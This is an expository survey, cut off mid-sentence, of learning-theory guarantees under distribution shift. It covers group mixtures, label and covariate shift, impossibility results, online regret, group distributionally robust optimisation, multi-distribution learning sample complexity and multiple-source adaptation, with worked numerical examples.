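# Prediction under changing group mixtures: guarantees for subpopulation shift and domain generalisation

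## How test data can differ from training data, and what a guarantee means then

A supervised learning algorithm takes labelled examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y, and returns a predictor that guesses the label of a new input. Learning theory provides guarantees for such predictors in the form of upper bounds on their error on unseen data. Almost all classical bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Distribution shift, where this assumption fails, is common. For example, a hospital may train a classifier on its summer patients and use it in winter, or a network of wildlife cameras may expand to a region with different species.

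Often the population divides into recognisable groups, such as hospitals, age bands, species or dialects, and the main difference between training and test data is each group's share of the data. Mathematicians can prove a good deal about this kind of change but almost nothing about arbitrary change.

### The iid guarantee and the step that fails

The standard assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that one fixed probability distribution P generates every training and test example, and no example influences another. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) states that most statistical learning guarantees rely on this assumption.

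We write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of a predictor f on one example. For a classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. The risk R_P(f) is the expected loss on an example from P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the predictor f̂ with the lowest average loss on the n training examples.

The proof that ERM works begins with the training sample. Suppose the class of candidate classifiers has VC dimension d, a standard measure of how rich a class is. Then with high probability the training average of every candidate lies within some ε of its risk under P, and ε shrinks like √(d/n). Let f_best be the candidate with the lowest risk. It follows that

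R_P(f̂) ≤ (training average of f̂) + ε ≤ (training average of f_best) + ε ≤ R_P(f_best) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because ERM chose f̂ to minimise the average training loss. The guarantee applies to future data because test examples also come from P, which makes R_P(f̂) the expected test loss.

Now suppose the test examples come from another distribution Q. The chain of inequalities still holds, since it involves only P, but the closing remark fails. The proof controls the error under P, while the error that matters is now the one under Q. A larger training sample only helps estimate the error under P more precisely.

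Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound, due to earlier work by Ben-David and others, that puts a price on the difference:

R_Q(f̂) ≤ min_f R_Q(f) + 2C√(d/n) + 2·(average change in the labelling rule) + 2·(total variation distance between P and Q).

Here C is a constant, and the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. Only one term depends on the sample size n, so if the labelling rule changes or the distributions are far apart, the bound stays large however much training data there is.

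### Groups, mixture weights and the risk of a mixture

Suppose the population consists of k groups, and group g has distribution P_g over inputs and labels. The mixture weights λ = (λ_1, …, λ_k) are the groups' shares of the data, so they are nonnegative and sum to one. The group risk R_g(f) is the expected loss of a predictor f on group g.

Taking an example from the mixture amounts to picking a group at random, group g with probability λ_g, and then taking an example from P_g. Given that the group is g, the expected loss is R_g(f). Averaging over the choice of group gives

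R_λ(f) = Σ_g λ_g R_g(f).

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski state this identity as the first lemma of *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use it in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, with classes as the groups. The identity is elementary but important. For a fixed predictor, the risk depends on the mixture only through k numbers, and it is linear in them.

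A predictor with 5% error on group A and 30% on group B has an overall error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% when A supplies 90% of the data and B 10%. Its error is 17.5% at equal shares and 27.5% at 10/90. An iid certificate of 7.5%, correctly computed on the first mixture, is therefore too low by a factor of almost four on the last, even though the predictor and both groups are unchanged. The error rises by 2.5 points for every ten points of share that move from A to B, because the two group risks differ by 25 points. If the group risks were equal, changing the shares would not change the error.

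The general bound from Tian's lecture is useless here. If the inputs of A and B do not overlap, the total variation distance between the 90/10 and 10/90 mixtures is 0.8, so the bound's last term alone is 1.6, and an error rate can never exceed 1. Knowing what kind of change to expect lets us use the group decomposition instead, which gives the exact answer.

It does not remove sampling error, though, which can be large when a shift puts most of the weight on a group with few test examples. If the 7.5% came from 1,000 test examples at shares 90/10, its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. Only 100 of those examples belong to group B, so the 30% figure has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The forecast of 27.5% for the reversed mixture depends almost entirely on the estimate for B, and its standard error is about 4.1 points, roughly five times that of the original certificate.

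What should a guarantee look like, then? Under iid data it is a statement about one distribution. Under a changing mixture it has to be a statement about a set of them, of the form "for every λ in this set, R_λ(f) is at most such-and-such". For the set of all mixtures the answer is immediate. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so R_λ(f) is at most the worst-group risk, and a mixture made up entirely of the worst group attains it. The predictor in the example has a guarantee of 30% over all mixtures of A and B. (Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a predictor to make that figure as small as possible.)

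### What changes and what stays fixed

The various named types of distribution shift are easiest to tell apart by which part of the data-generating process stays the same under each one.

| Setting | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | The mixture weights λ | The distribution of inputs and labels within each group |
| Label shift | The shares of the classes | The distribution of inputs within each class |
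| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The probability of each label given the input |
| Domain generalisation | The domain: the test domain is absent from training | Whatever link between old and new domains the theory assumes |

Label shift is subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) motivates it with a pneumonia classifier. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but in January the unchanged classifier flags 5% of patients. If there is an epidemic, the share of sick patients has risen, while the disease looks much the same on an X-ray as before.

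Lipton and colleagues also ask what would happen if cough were the only feature, and some invented numbers show why the choice of assumption matters. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, and 10% of other patients do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 10.1% of all patients cough, and a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability 0.9%. At a prevalence of 5%, 14% of patients cough, and a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability 32%. Under label shift, the rate of coughing within each class stays the same, but the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia rises by a factor of 36.

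Suppose a clinic has last year's labelled records and this month's patients without diagnoses, and the rate of coughing has risen from 10.1% to 14%. Under label shift, the prevalence of pneumonia is now 5%. Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a cough is still 0.9%, the extra coughing has some other cause, and the prevalence is about 0.13%. Both explanations fit all the clinic's data. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone are not enough to distinguish the two shifts. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb from research on causality that label shift suits problems where the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits problems where the features cause the label.

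*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) examines cases that are both label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the new probability of a class given an input is the old probability multiplied by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This leaves probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged. So if the input determines the label with certainty, a change in class shares is also a covariate shift.

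Subpopulation shift is a case of covariate shift if all groups share one labelling rule, because a change in their shares then only alters how often each input appears. If the groups' rules differ and the input does not reveal the group, the correct prediction for the same input depends on the mixture. For example, a word may be an insult in one community and a greeting in another, so the probability that it is an insult depends on how much of the text comes from each community.

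Pure label shift and pure covariate shift are popular because they are easy to compute with, but both have been criticised as too narrow for common tasks, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports. That paper studies a shift that combines the two. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) relaxes the assumptions differently, letting the label and some chosen features z shift together while the remaining features keep their distribution given the label and z. When z takes only a few values, this is subpopulation shift again, with one group for every combination of label and z. The group framework is broad because whoever sets up the problem chooses the groups, but finer groups have fewer examples each.

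In domain generalisation, the training data again come from several domains, each with its own distribution, but the predictions are for a domain that was not among them. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that mixtures of the training domains "interpolate" between them, and they treat any other test distribution as extrapolation. Interpolation in this sense is the same as subpopulation shift. Under extrapolation, the identity for R_λ(f) is no help without an assumption about how the new domain relates to the training domains.

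### No assumption, no guarantee

The need for some such assumption is a theorem, and the simplest version takes two lines.

- Pick a region of inputs that the training data never reach, and let two test distributions Q_0 and Q_1 take the same inputs from it, with label 0 on all of them under Q_0 and label 1 under Q_1.
- Whatever a classifier predicts there, its error under Q_0 and its error under Q_1 add up to exactly 1, so at least one of the two is 1/2 or more.

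The training data does not favour Q_0 over Q_1. Unlabelled test inputs do not help either, because they look the same in both cases. In the worst case, the learner can do no better than a coin toss, however much data it has and whatever algorithm it uses.

The construction still works under covariate shift, which requires the label rule to be the same in training and test, because training defines no label rule where it has no inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states more precisely that, outside the support of the training inputs, the conditional distribution of the label is arbitrary, and error bounds that average over it become meaningless.

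Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a learner can fail even when the test inputs are close to the training inputs. In their example, the training inputs are odd multiples of a small number ξ in the unit interval, and the test inputs are even multiples. The classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. The two input distributions differ by only ξ under the distance suited to thresholds, which compares the probability they give to any interval. All training labels are 0, but the test labels may be all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and no learner can distinguish them. The paper proves that for every learner and every sample size there is a labelling on which, with probability at least 1/2, the test error is at least 1/2.

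A learner with unlabelled test inputs could reweight its training examples to resemble them, but a pair of tasks from Ben-David and colleagues suggests that this is risky too. In both tasks, the training inputs are uniform on the unit interval, and their label is 1 except on a stretch near the right-hand end, where it is 0. The label is 1 again on a last short segment beyond that stretch, which contains all the test inputs. The best threshold for the training data predicts 0 on this segment, even though the training labels there are 1. If the test labels are 1, ordinary training gives 100% test error and reweighting reduces it to zero. If the test labels are 0, ordinary training gives no test error and reweighting raises it to 100%. (The second task violates covariate shift in this simplified version, but the proof of their theorem fixes that by interleaving the points as before.) The learner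 can't use the unlabelled data to decide whether to reweight, because those data are identical in the two tasks.

Their analysis also shows that two conditions together are enough. The input distributions must be close in the sense above, and some single classifier in the class must do well on both training and test data. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. I would not dismiss that assumption in general, because the result is about learners whose training inputs may miss the test inputs altogether, and the paper notes that the difficulty eases when the same points come up several times.

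Fixed groups close the loophole more directly. If every group has a positive share of the training data, a new mixture of the same groups cannot put weight where training data could never fall, and the labels within each group follow the same rule as in training. Q_0 and Q_1 therefore cannot both be mixtures of the training groups. The problem returns if a group has a training share of zero, which is why Lipton and colleagues require every class in the test data to occur in training too.

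### Regret when the mixture changes over time

The setting so far has one training phase and one test mixture. Many systems instead predict in rounds t = 1, …, T and may update between rounds. In round t the learner commits to a predictor f_t, the data are drawn from the mixture with weights λ_t, and the expected loss is R_{λ_t}(f_t).

A bound on total loss alone is not very informative, because some mixtures are hard for every predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that if an adversary picks the mixtures and only total loss counts, the learner's best strategy is to play the same worst-case predictor in every round, and the adversary's is to pick the same worst mixture. The learner then gains nothing by learning from earlier rounds. Online learning theorists therefore subtract a comparator's loss from the total loss and call the difference regret. The comparator is a predictor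 or sequence of predictors chosen with hindsight, and the choice of comparator determines how meaningful a regret bound is.

**Static regret** compares with the best single predictor:

Σ_t R_{λ_t}(f_t) − min_f Σ_t R_{λ_t}(f).

**Dynamic regret** compares with the best predictor for each round separately:

Σ_t R_{λ_t}(f_t) − Σ_t min_f R_{λ_t}(f).

**Group regret** applies when each round brings an example from one group. For group g it is the static regret over the rounds of that group alone. With ℓ_t(f) for the loss of f on the example of round t, it equals

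Σ_{t in g} ℓ_t(f_t) − min_f Σ_{t in g} ℓ_t(f).

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The average regret per round then goes to zero, so the learner eventually does as well as its comparator on average.

Let f_1 be the predictor from before, with 5% error on A and 30% on B, and let f_2 have 30% error on A and 5% on B. Suppose these are the only two predictors available. All the data come from A for the first 500 rounds and from B for the next 500. In expectation, a learner that always uses f_1 makes 25 mistakes in the first half and 150 in the second, for a total of 175. Always using f_2 gives the same expected total, so the learner's static regret is zero. Using the better predictor in each round would give 50 expected mistakes, so the learner's dynamic regret is 125. Its expected group regret is 0 for A and 125 for B. A learner can therefore have zero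 static regret even when its error rate on B is six times the lowest available.

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives a small example of the same gap. Over T rounds, the loss of an action x is x² in the first half and x² − 2x in the second. The best fixed action is 1/2, and the best sequence plays 0 and then 1. Their total losses differ by T/4, so a single change is enough to make the gap between these comparators proportional to T.

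Researchers disagree about which comparator to use. Bai and colleagues reject static regret for changing class shares, arguing that no fixed model can be expected to do well throughout. Rosenfeld and colleagues adopt it for domain generalisation, where they hope to find a single predictor that does reasonably well on all domains. Both positions seem right for their own problem. Static regret is a meaningful target when some fixed predictor is good on every group, but it is close to meaningless when predictors that do well on one group do badly on another, as with A and B above.

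Dynamic regret is the more demanding target, and no learner can reach it without a limit on change. With the same f_1 and f_2, suppose a fair coin decides before each round whether all the data come from A or all from B. The learner must choose a predictor before it sees the result, so its expected error is 17.5% whichever it chooses. The comparator is chosen with hindsight and always has 5% error. The expected dynamic regret is therefore 0.125 T, and learning cannot reduce it because past rounds carry no information about the next toss.

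The natural measure of how much the mixture moves is the variation

V_T = Σ_{t=2}^{T} Σ_g |λ_{t,g} − λ_{t−1,g}|.

A single jump from 90/10 to 10/90 adds 1.6 to V_T. Under coin tossing, half the rounds bring a complete switch, each adding 2, so V_T is about T. Besbes and colleagues measure variation by how far the cost functions themselves move. They prove that if the permitted variation grows in proportion to T, every policy has worst-case dynamic regret proportional to T. If it grows more slowly than T, they construct policies with sublinear dynamic regret for convex costs. This second result carries over to changing mixtures because, with losses between 0 and 1, the risk function moves by no more than the mixture weights do, so a small V_T implies a small variation in their sense.

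The coin-tossing argument requires the learner to choose a predictor before observing the group. If it observes the group first, it plays f_1 on A and f_2 on B, and its dynamic regret is zero even though the mixture changes as much as possible.

### The questions that fix a setting

What the learner observes matters as much as what changes. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) studies drifting class proportions in two versions. In the first, the learner sees the true label after every prediction. In the second, it never does, and has only labelled data from before deployment and a stream of unlabelled inputs. The two versions call for different algorithms, so it is worth checking what the learner observes before comparing two guarantees.

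| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test mixture inside the training groups? | The risk is Σ_g λ_g R_g(f) and never exceeds the worst-group risk | A bound needs an added assumption that links the new domain to the old ones |
| Is group membership visible? | The learner can estimate each group risk, and can choose its predictor by group if it sees the group before predicting | The learner must infer the groups or protect every subpopulation above some size |
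| Do labels arrive after the predictions? | The learner can observe its own losses and correct itself | The learner must infer the current mixture from inputs, which requires an assumption such as label shift |
| Does the mixture move during use? | The guarantee is usually a regret bound, and against a moving comparator it generally depends on V_T | A bound on the risk of one fixed predictor can be enough |

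## One fixed predictor for the worst mixture of known groups

Suppose a developer knows the groups and has training examples from each, but does not know which mixture the predictor will face in use and cannot change the predictor after training. A cautious developer picks the predictor whose highest risk across all mixtures is lowest. A simple algorithm solves this problem, and theorists know fairly precisely how much data it takes.

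### The worst mixture is a single group

Recall that a fixed predictor's risk on a mixture is a weighted average of its group risks, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. A guarantee about infinitely many mixtures therefore comes down to k numbers. Group DRO looks for the predictor that attains

OPT = min_f max_g R_g(f),

where f ranges over the class of candidate predictors.

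The same reasoning applies when only some mixtures are possible. The risk is linear in B's share, so if that share must lie between 10% and 40% in the running example, the worst case is at one of those two ends. For f_1, which has 5% error on A and 30% on B, the worst case is 15% error, when B's share is 40%.

Training only on the worst group may not reduce the worst-group risk. The worst group of f_1 is B, but training on B alone leads to f_2, which has 5% error on B and 30% on A, so the worst-group risk is still 30%. A more useful training mixture is one on which no available predictor does well. With only f_1 and f_2 to choose from, that mixture is half A and half B, and both predictors have 17.5% error on it.

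### A game between two players

*Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) describes the known algorithms for this task as a zero-sum game between a learner, which picks predictors to make the loss small, and an adversary, which picks groups to make it large. Both players are parts of one training procedure. We write q_t for the adversary's weights in round t, to distinguish them from the mixture that real data will have. One common version runs as follows.

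1. Start with equal weights, q_{1,g} = 1/k.
2. Train f_t to have nearly the lowest possible risk on the mixture with weights q_t. This is ordinary ERM on reweighted data.
3. Estimate R_g(f_t) for every group, multiply the weight of group g by exp(η R_g(f_t)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. After T rounds, output the randomised predictor F, which picks one of f_1, …, f_T uniformly at random for each prediction.

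The exponential update in step 3 is called Hedge, or multiplicative weights. With f_1 and f_2 as the only candidates and η = 1 (far too large in practice, but easy to follow), the two predictors tie in the first round. If the learner plays f_1, B has the higher loss and its weight rises from 50% to 56%. f_2 is now better on the reweighted data, so the learner plays it and the weights return to 50/50. The learner keeps alternating between the two, and F has 17.5% error on each group. If there is also a third predictor f_3 with 12% error on both groups, the learner plays it in the first round. Its losses on A and B are equal, so the weights never change and F is f_3.

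The general guarantee needs two inequalities, the first of which bounds the learner's risk. Some predictor has risk at most OPT on every group, and hence on every mixture. So if the risk of f_t on the mixture q_t is within ε_1 of the best possible, then R_{q_t}(f_t) ≤ OPT + ε_1.

The second concerns the adversary. Let W_t be the sum of the weights before rescaling, so W_1 = k. With losses between 0 and 1 and η at most 1, the inequality e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² gives

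W_{t+1} ≤ W_t · (1 + η R_{q_t}(f_t) + η²) ≤ W_t · exp(η R_{q_t}(f_t) + η²).

Multiplying over all rounds bounds W_{T+1} from above. It is also at least as large as the weight of any one group, exp(η Σ_t R_g(f_t)). Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT gives, for every group g,

(1/T) Σ_t R_g(f_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t R_{q_t}(f_t) + (ln k)/(ηT) + η.

The left side is the expected risk of F on group g. Choosing η = √(ln k / T) and inserting the first inequality yields

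R_g(F) ≤ OPT + ε_1 + 2√(ln k / T) for every group g.

With 20 groups, the last term drops to 0.05 after about 4,800 rounds. The number of groups affects this term only through its logarithm, so 400 groups would require twice as many rounds.

The argument assumes that the learner can find a near-optimal predictor for any given mixture. Nobody can certify this for a large neural network, and the evidence for group DRO on such networks comes from benchmarks instead (see What experiments on real shifts show). The argument also assumes that every training example is labelled with its group. Protecting unnamed subpopulations is a different problem, covered under hidden group membership.

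### How much data it takes

Learning theorists call this task multi-distribution learning and study how many samples it requires. Given a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, the goal is to find a predictor, possibly randomised, whose worst-group risk is at most OPT + ε. The number of samples required depends on whether the learner can choose during training which group to sample next.

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that order (d+k)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner can choose which group to sample from. This matches a known lower bound. Awasthi and colleagues report that a learner whose samples are fixed in advance needs order dk/ε² examples. For example, with d = 10, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, one group alone needs about 10 × 400 = 4,000 examples. Twenty groups need about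 12,000 if the learner can choose the group and 80,000 if it can't. In the (d+k)/ε² formula, the learner can be thought of as using d/ε² examples once to learn, and another 1/ε² per group to measure an error rate to within ε.

A construction from *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows why the choice matters so much. Some classifier in the class is perfect on all groups, but some groups take more examples to learn than others, and the learner does not know which. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, let one group need 1,000 examples, ten groups need 100 each, and the other 89 need 10 each.

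- A learner with three rounds of sampling draws 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups it has not yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one. The total is 3,100.
- A learner with two rounds has to skip a step. It can draw 10 from every group and then 1,000 from each of the 11 suspects, or 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the one that remains. Either way it needs at least 11,000.
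- A learner with one round must treat every group as if it were the hardest, which takes 100,000.

Most real datasets are of the last kind, because they were collected before training began. Group DRO can reweight a small group's examples in such a dataset, but reweighting adds no information about that group. The rate that requires fewer examples applies when a developer can order more labels from a chosen hospital or region.

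Getting down to (d+k)/ε² took some ingenuity. The game lasts order 1/ε² rounds, and each round needs order (d+k)/ε² examples, so drawing fresh data every time costs (d+k)/ε⁴, or about 4.8 million examples at the values above. Zhang and colleagues instead keep one growing pool per group and reuse it in every round. The pool for group g has to be proportional to the largest weight that g has had so far, which makes the total

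(d+k)/ε² × Σ_g max_t q_{t,g}.

If every group reached nearly full weight at some point, the sum would be close to k and the saving would disappear. The hardest part of the proof shows that the sum stays below a power of a logarithm. Roughly, a group needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to go from weight 1/8 to weight 1/4, because the learner keeps training on that group as its weight rises. At most eight groups can have weight 1/8 at the same time, and the game lasts only on the order of (log k)/ε² rounds, so only about log k groups can ever reach weight 1/4.

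Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached almost the same bound, with a slightly larger extra factor. His method narrows the range of the groups' losses and then calls itself recursively. The narrowing helps because Hedge needs fewer rounds when the losses are closer together. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method's running time is exponential.

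These results improve on earlier bounds, one of which was (d+k)/ε² + dk/ε. In the small example, that bound gives 16,000 instead of 12,000, which hardly matters. With d = k = 1,000 and the same ε, it gives 20.8 million instead of 800,000.

These figures describe how the required number of examples grows, and are unsuitable for planning data collection. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues has explicit constants, and for d = 10, k = 20, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, its formula for pool size gives more than five trillion examples. The constants are surely loose, but no theorem guarantees success with 12,000 examples.

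### How often the learner must go back for more data

When an algorithm chooses the next group as it runs, each change of plan requires another round of collecting and labelling data, and sample counts don't include the number of rounds. A direct implementation of the algorithm above collects new data in each of its order (log k)/ε² rounds. That is about 1,200 rounds in the small example, more than a hospital network can carry out.

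Haghtalab and colleagues keep the same game but collect data less often. Each time the learner collects, it draws a constant factor more from each group than the weights so far require, and it collects again only when some group's weight requires more data than was drawn. With a factor of 2 and 20 groups, a weight that starts at 1/20 and can never exceed 1 triggers a new collection at most about four times, so all groups together trigger at most about 86. For k groups, the number of collections is at most of order k log k and does not depend on ε.

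A finer rule for when to return reduces the number to about √k, while the total sample size stays of order (d+k)/ε² up to logarithms. The proof relies on a lemma with the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 40 million at these values, so for 20 groups the simpler bound is the informative one. The √k result matters for very large k.

If some predictor is perfect on all groups, far fewer rounds are enough. With r rounds, the best possible sample size is about d/ε times a power of k whose exponent shrinks like 1/r. Three rounds reduce the dependence on k from k to √k, and about log k rounds are necessary and sufficient for the full saving. Without a perfect predictor, Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether a number of rounds polynomial in log(k/ε) could suffice. They show that it can't suffice at high accuracy for methods that use their data only to train on mixtures and to measure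 error rates.

### Less noise in the labels helps less than expected

The order 1/ε² comes from making no assumption about the labels. When a perfect classifier exists, learning one group takes order d/ε examples. Learning k groups takes order (d+k)/ε if the learner can choose which group each example comes from, which is 600 in the small example. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies the case in between, where one classifier in the class is best for every group and each label disagrees with it with probability at most η < 1/2. When η is constant, one group still takes order d/ε examples, so one might hope that k groups still take order (d+k)/ε.

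It does not. At a noise rate of 25%, they prove that any learner needs order

d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

examples. The second part of the minimum is the price of learning each group separately, so sharing data between groups helps only when d is larger than 1/ε. Even then each group costs 1/ε².

The obstacle is certifying that a predictor is near-optimal on each group. A learner that already has good predictors for all groups can use them to check this with few examples. Without them, it must distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes order 1/ε² examples from each group, unless it uses d/ε examples to learn the group outright. With several groups, the learner must determine which ones its current predictor already works well on, so it cannot avoid needing this many examples.

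In the small example the formula gives 4,200, seven times the hoped-for 600 and no better than the 4,000 for learning each group separately. (The theorem itself requires d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so the small numbers only illustrate the formula.)

The lower bound holds even when the learner may return a different predictor for each group, so it also holds when the learner must return one predictor for all groups. Hanashiro and colleagues also give algorithms with matching sample sizes, but these rely on returning several predictors. Whether learning a single shared predictor needs more samples is an open question.

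### Why the output is randomised

The guarantee for F applies to an average over f_1, …, f_T, and each of these predictors may be much worse than that average on some group. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an extreme example. Suppose there are k inputs, group i contains only input i, and predictor i is wrong only on input i. Picking a predictor at random gives an error of 1/k on every group, or 5% for 20 groups, but each predictor has 100% error on one group.

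Drawing one predictor from F and deploying it permanently is therefore not enough. In general, this guarantees only that, with probability at least 1/2, its error on every group is at most 2k(OPT + ε). With 20 groups and OPT + ε = 10%, that bound is 400%, which is vacuous. Developers instead have to draw a new predictor for each prediction, so two identical patients may receive different diagnoses, which many developers would want to avoid.

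If the risk is convex in the model's parameters, as it is for linear models with the usual training losses, averaging the parameters of f_1, …, f_T gives a model that is at least as good as F on every group. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*. They also let the number of groups that the learner can sample vary from round to round, as it would if the number of available human reviewers changed. For losses between 0 and 1 with bounded gradients, on the order of (k log k)/ε² examples suffice whether the learner samples one group per round, all of them, or any fixed number in between.

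For classification error, which is not convex, requiring a deterministic output can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the output must be a single classifier from the class, the worst-case number of samples goes back up to order dk/ε², even when the learner can choose which group to sample from. Allowing classifiers outside the class may help. In the extreme case above, a majority vote of the k predictors is right on every input when k is at least 3.

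However, no such combination works efficiently in general. Larsen and colleagues take n inputs and n subsets of them. For each subset they create two groups, both uniform over the subset, with every label 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. A predictor that tosses a coin on each input has 50% error on all 2n groups. A deterministic predictor can match this only if it assigns label 1 to exactly half of every subset. It is NP-hard to tell whether such a labelling exists or whether every labelling is badly unbalanced on some subset. So, under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, no polynomial-time learner can always find a near-optimal deterministic classifier that is also quick to evaluate. More data would not help, because the result holds even for a learner that knows all the group distributions exactly.

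The construction depends on groups that label the same input differently, like the two communities in which one word is an insult or a greeting. When all groups share the same labelling rule, Larsen and colleagues can remove the randomness with little extra data. Their algorithm draws one predictor from F for each possible input and always uses that predictor's answer for that input. Each group's error is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so it stays close to its expected value. The exceptions are inputs that make up a sizeable part of some group, which the algorithm finds first and treats separately. The extra data is of order k/ε² up to logarithms, about 8,000 examples in the small case, and the method requires a finite set of possible inputs.

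### Whether worst-group risk is the right target

Even a perfect solution to the group DRO problem may be a poor choice. Among f_1, f_2 and f_3, group DRO picks f_3 because its worst-group risk is 12%, compared with 30% for the others. But when B's share is b, f_1 has error 5% + 25% × b, which is below 12% when b is below 28%. On the original 90/10 mixture, choosing f_3 instead of f_1 raises the error from 7.5% to 12%. A clinic where B's share varies between 5% and 25% would always be better off with f_1.

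Group DRO selects f_3 because it minimises the worst case over all mixtures, including one made up entirely of B. If the developer can rule out shares of B above 25%, the worst case for f_1 is 11.25%, and minimising the worst case over the remaining mixtures selects f_1 instead. Someone has to supply that range from knowledge of the application, since the training data contain no information about future mixtures. I think a rough range is usually better than none, because a share of 100% is rarely a serious possibility.

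Groups with noisy labels cause a different problem. Suppose label noise keeps every predictor's error on B at 28% or more, and the choice is between f_1, with 5% error on A and 30% on B, and f_4, with 20% on A and 28% on B. Group DRO selects f_4, which adds 15 points of error on A to remove 2 on B. In the game, B has the larger loss whatever the learner does, so its weight keeps growing until A has almost no weight. The average error of f_4 is lower than that of f_1 only when B makes up more than 88% of the mixture.

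One reply is to minimise worst-case regret instead of worst-case risk. Regret here is the gap between a predictor's risk and the best risk attainable on the same mixture, with no rounds or learning over time involved. Write R_g* for the lowest risk that any predictor in the class has on group g. Minimax regret optimisation looks for the predictor that attains

min_f max_g [R_g(f) − R_g*].

In the noisy example, f_1 has a regret of 0 points on A and 2 on B, while f_4 has a regret of 15 on A and 0 on B. The new criterion selects f_1.

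The largest regret over all mixtures again occurs at a single group. The regret of f on a mixture λ is R_λ(f) − min_{f'} R_λ(f'). Since R_λ(f) is linear in λ and a minimum of linear functions is concave, the regret is convex in λ. A convex function on the set of mixtures takes its largest value at a corner, which is a single group. The two-player algorithm also works for regret, with R_g(f_t) − R_g* replacing R_g(f_t) in the training objective and in the weight update.

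The two criteria can disagree only when some groups are harder than others, meaning that R_g* differs between them. If R_g* is the same for all groups, each group's regret is its risk minus the same constant, so the criteria rank all predictors identically. With f_1, f_2 and f_3, the best attainable error is 5% on both groups, so minimax regret also selects f_3 and is open to the same objection about the 28% threshold.

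Regret is not always the better choice, because it treats R_g* as fixed when it depends on the class of predictors and on the features. If B looks hard only because the clinic measures B's patients badly, a small regret on B hides a problem that better measurements would fix. And if each error does the same harm, a 30% error rate harms patients in B just as much when it is nearly the best available. I would use regret when the groups differ mainly in how noisy their labels are, and worst-group risk when people in each group have a claim to a low error rate rather than just a low regret.

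Minimising regret also takes more data, because the learner has to estimate R_g* for each group. Training on every group separately does this with order d/ε² examples per group. The total is then dk/ε², or 80,000 in the small example, which loses the saving from choosing groups adaptively. Under bounded label noise, Hanashiro and colleagues prove that some increase is unavoidable in certain cases. They show that a learner needs at least order k√d/ε examples to compete with the unknown best error of each group. This exceeds their bound for a known noise rate only when d lies well between 1/ε² and k², which requires many more than 1/ε groups. In the small example, with 20 groups and ε = 0.05, 1/ε² and k² are both 400, so no value of d meets this condition.

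## Combining one predictor per group so that it works for every mixture

Group DRO trains on examples from all the groups together, which is not always possible. Privacy rules may stop hospitals from pooling patient records, and a speech laboratory may no longer have the recordings used to train an old model. But the trained predictors may still be available. Suppose each group g has its own predictor h_g, whose loss on that group is at most ε. Multiple-source adaptation is the problem of combining these k predictors into one whose loss is about ε on every mixture, without knowing the mixture. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* that such a combination exists, although the most obvious candidate fails.

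### A fixed average can fail

That candidate is a weighted average of the predictors, with the same weights for every input. Mansour and colleagues show that it can fail, using an example with only two inputs. Group A contains only input a, whose label is 1, and group B contains only input b, whose label is 0. Let h_A predict 1 everywhere and h_B predict 0 everywhere, so each is perfect on its own group.

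An average that gives h_A weight w predicts w on both inputs. Its absolute loss is 1 − w on a and w on b, so its loss on the even mixture is 1/2 for every w. Even though ε is zero here, no choice of weights does better than always answering 1/2. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) proves similar results for other losses. For cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), the worst-mixture loss of any fixed average can be at least log k even when every h_g is perfect on its own group.

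### Weights that depend on the input

The remedy is to trust each predictor most on the inputs that are typical of its group. Let D_g(x) be the probability of input x in group g, and let z_1, …, z_k be nonnegative numbers that sum to one. The distribution-weighted rule is

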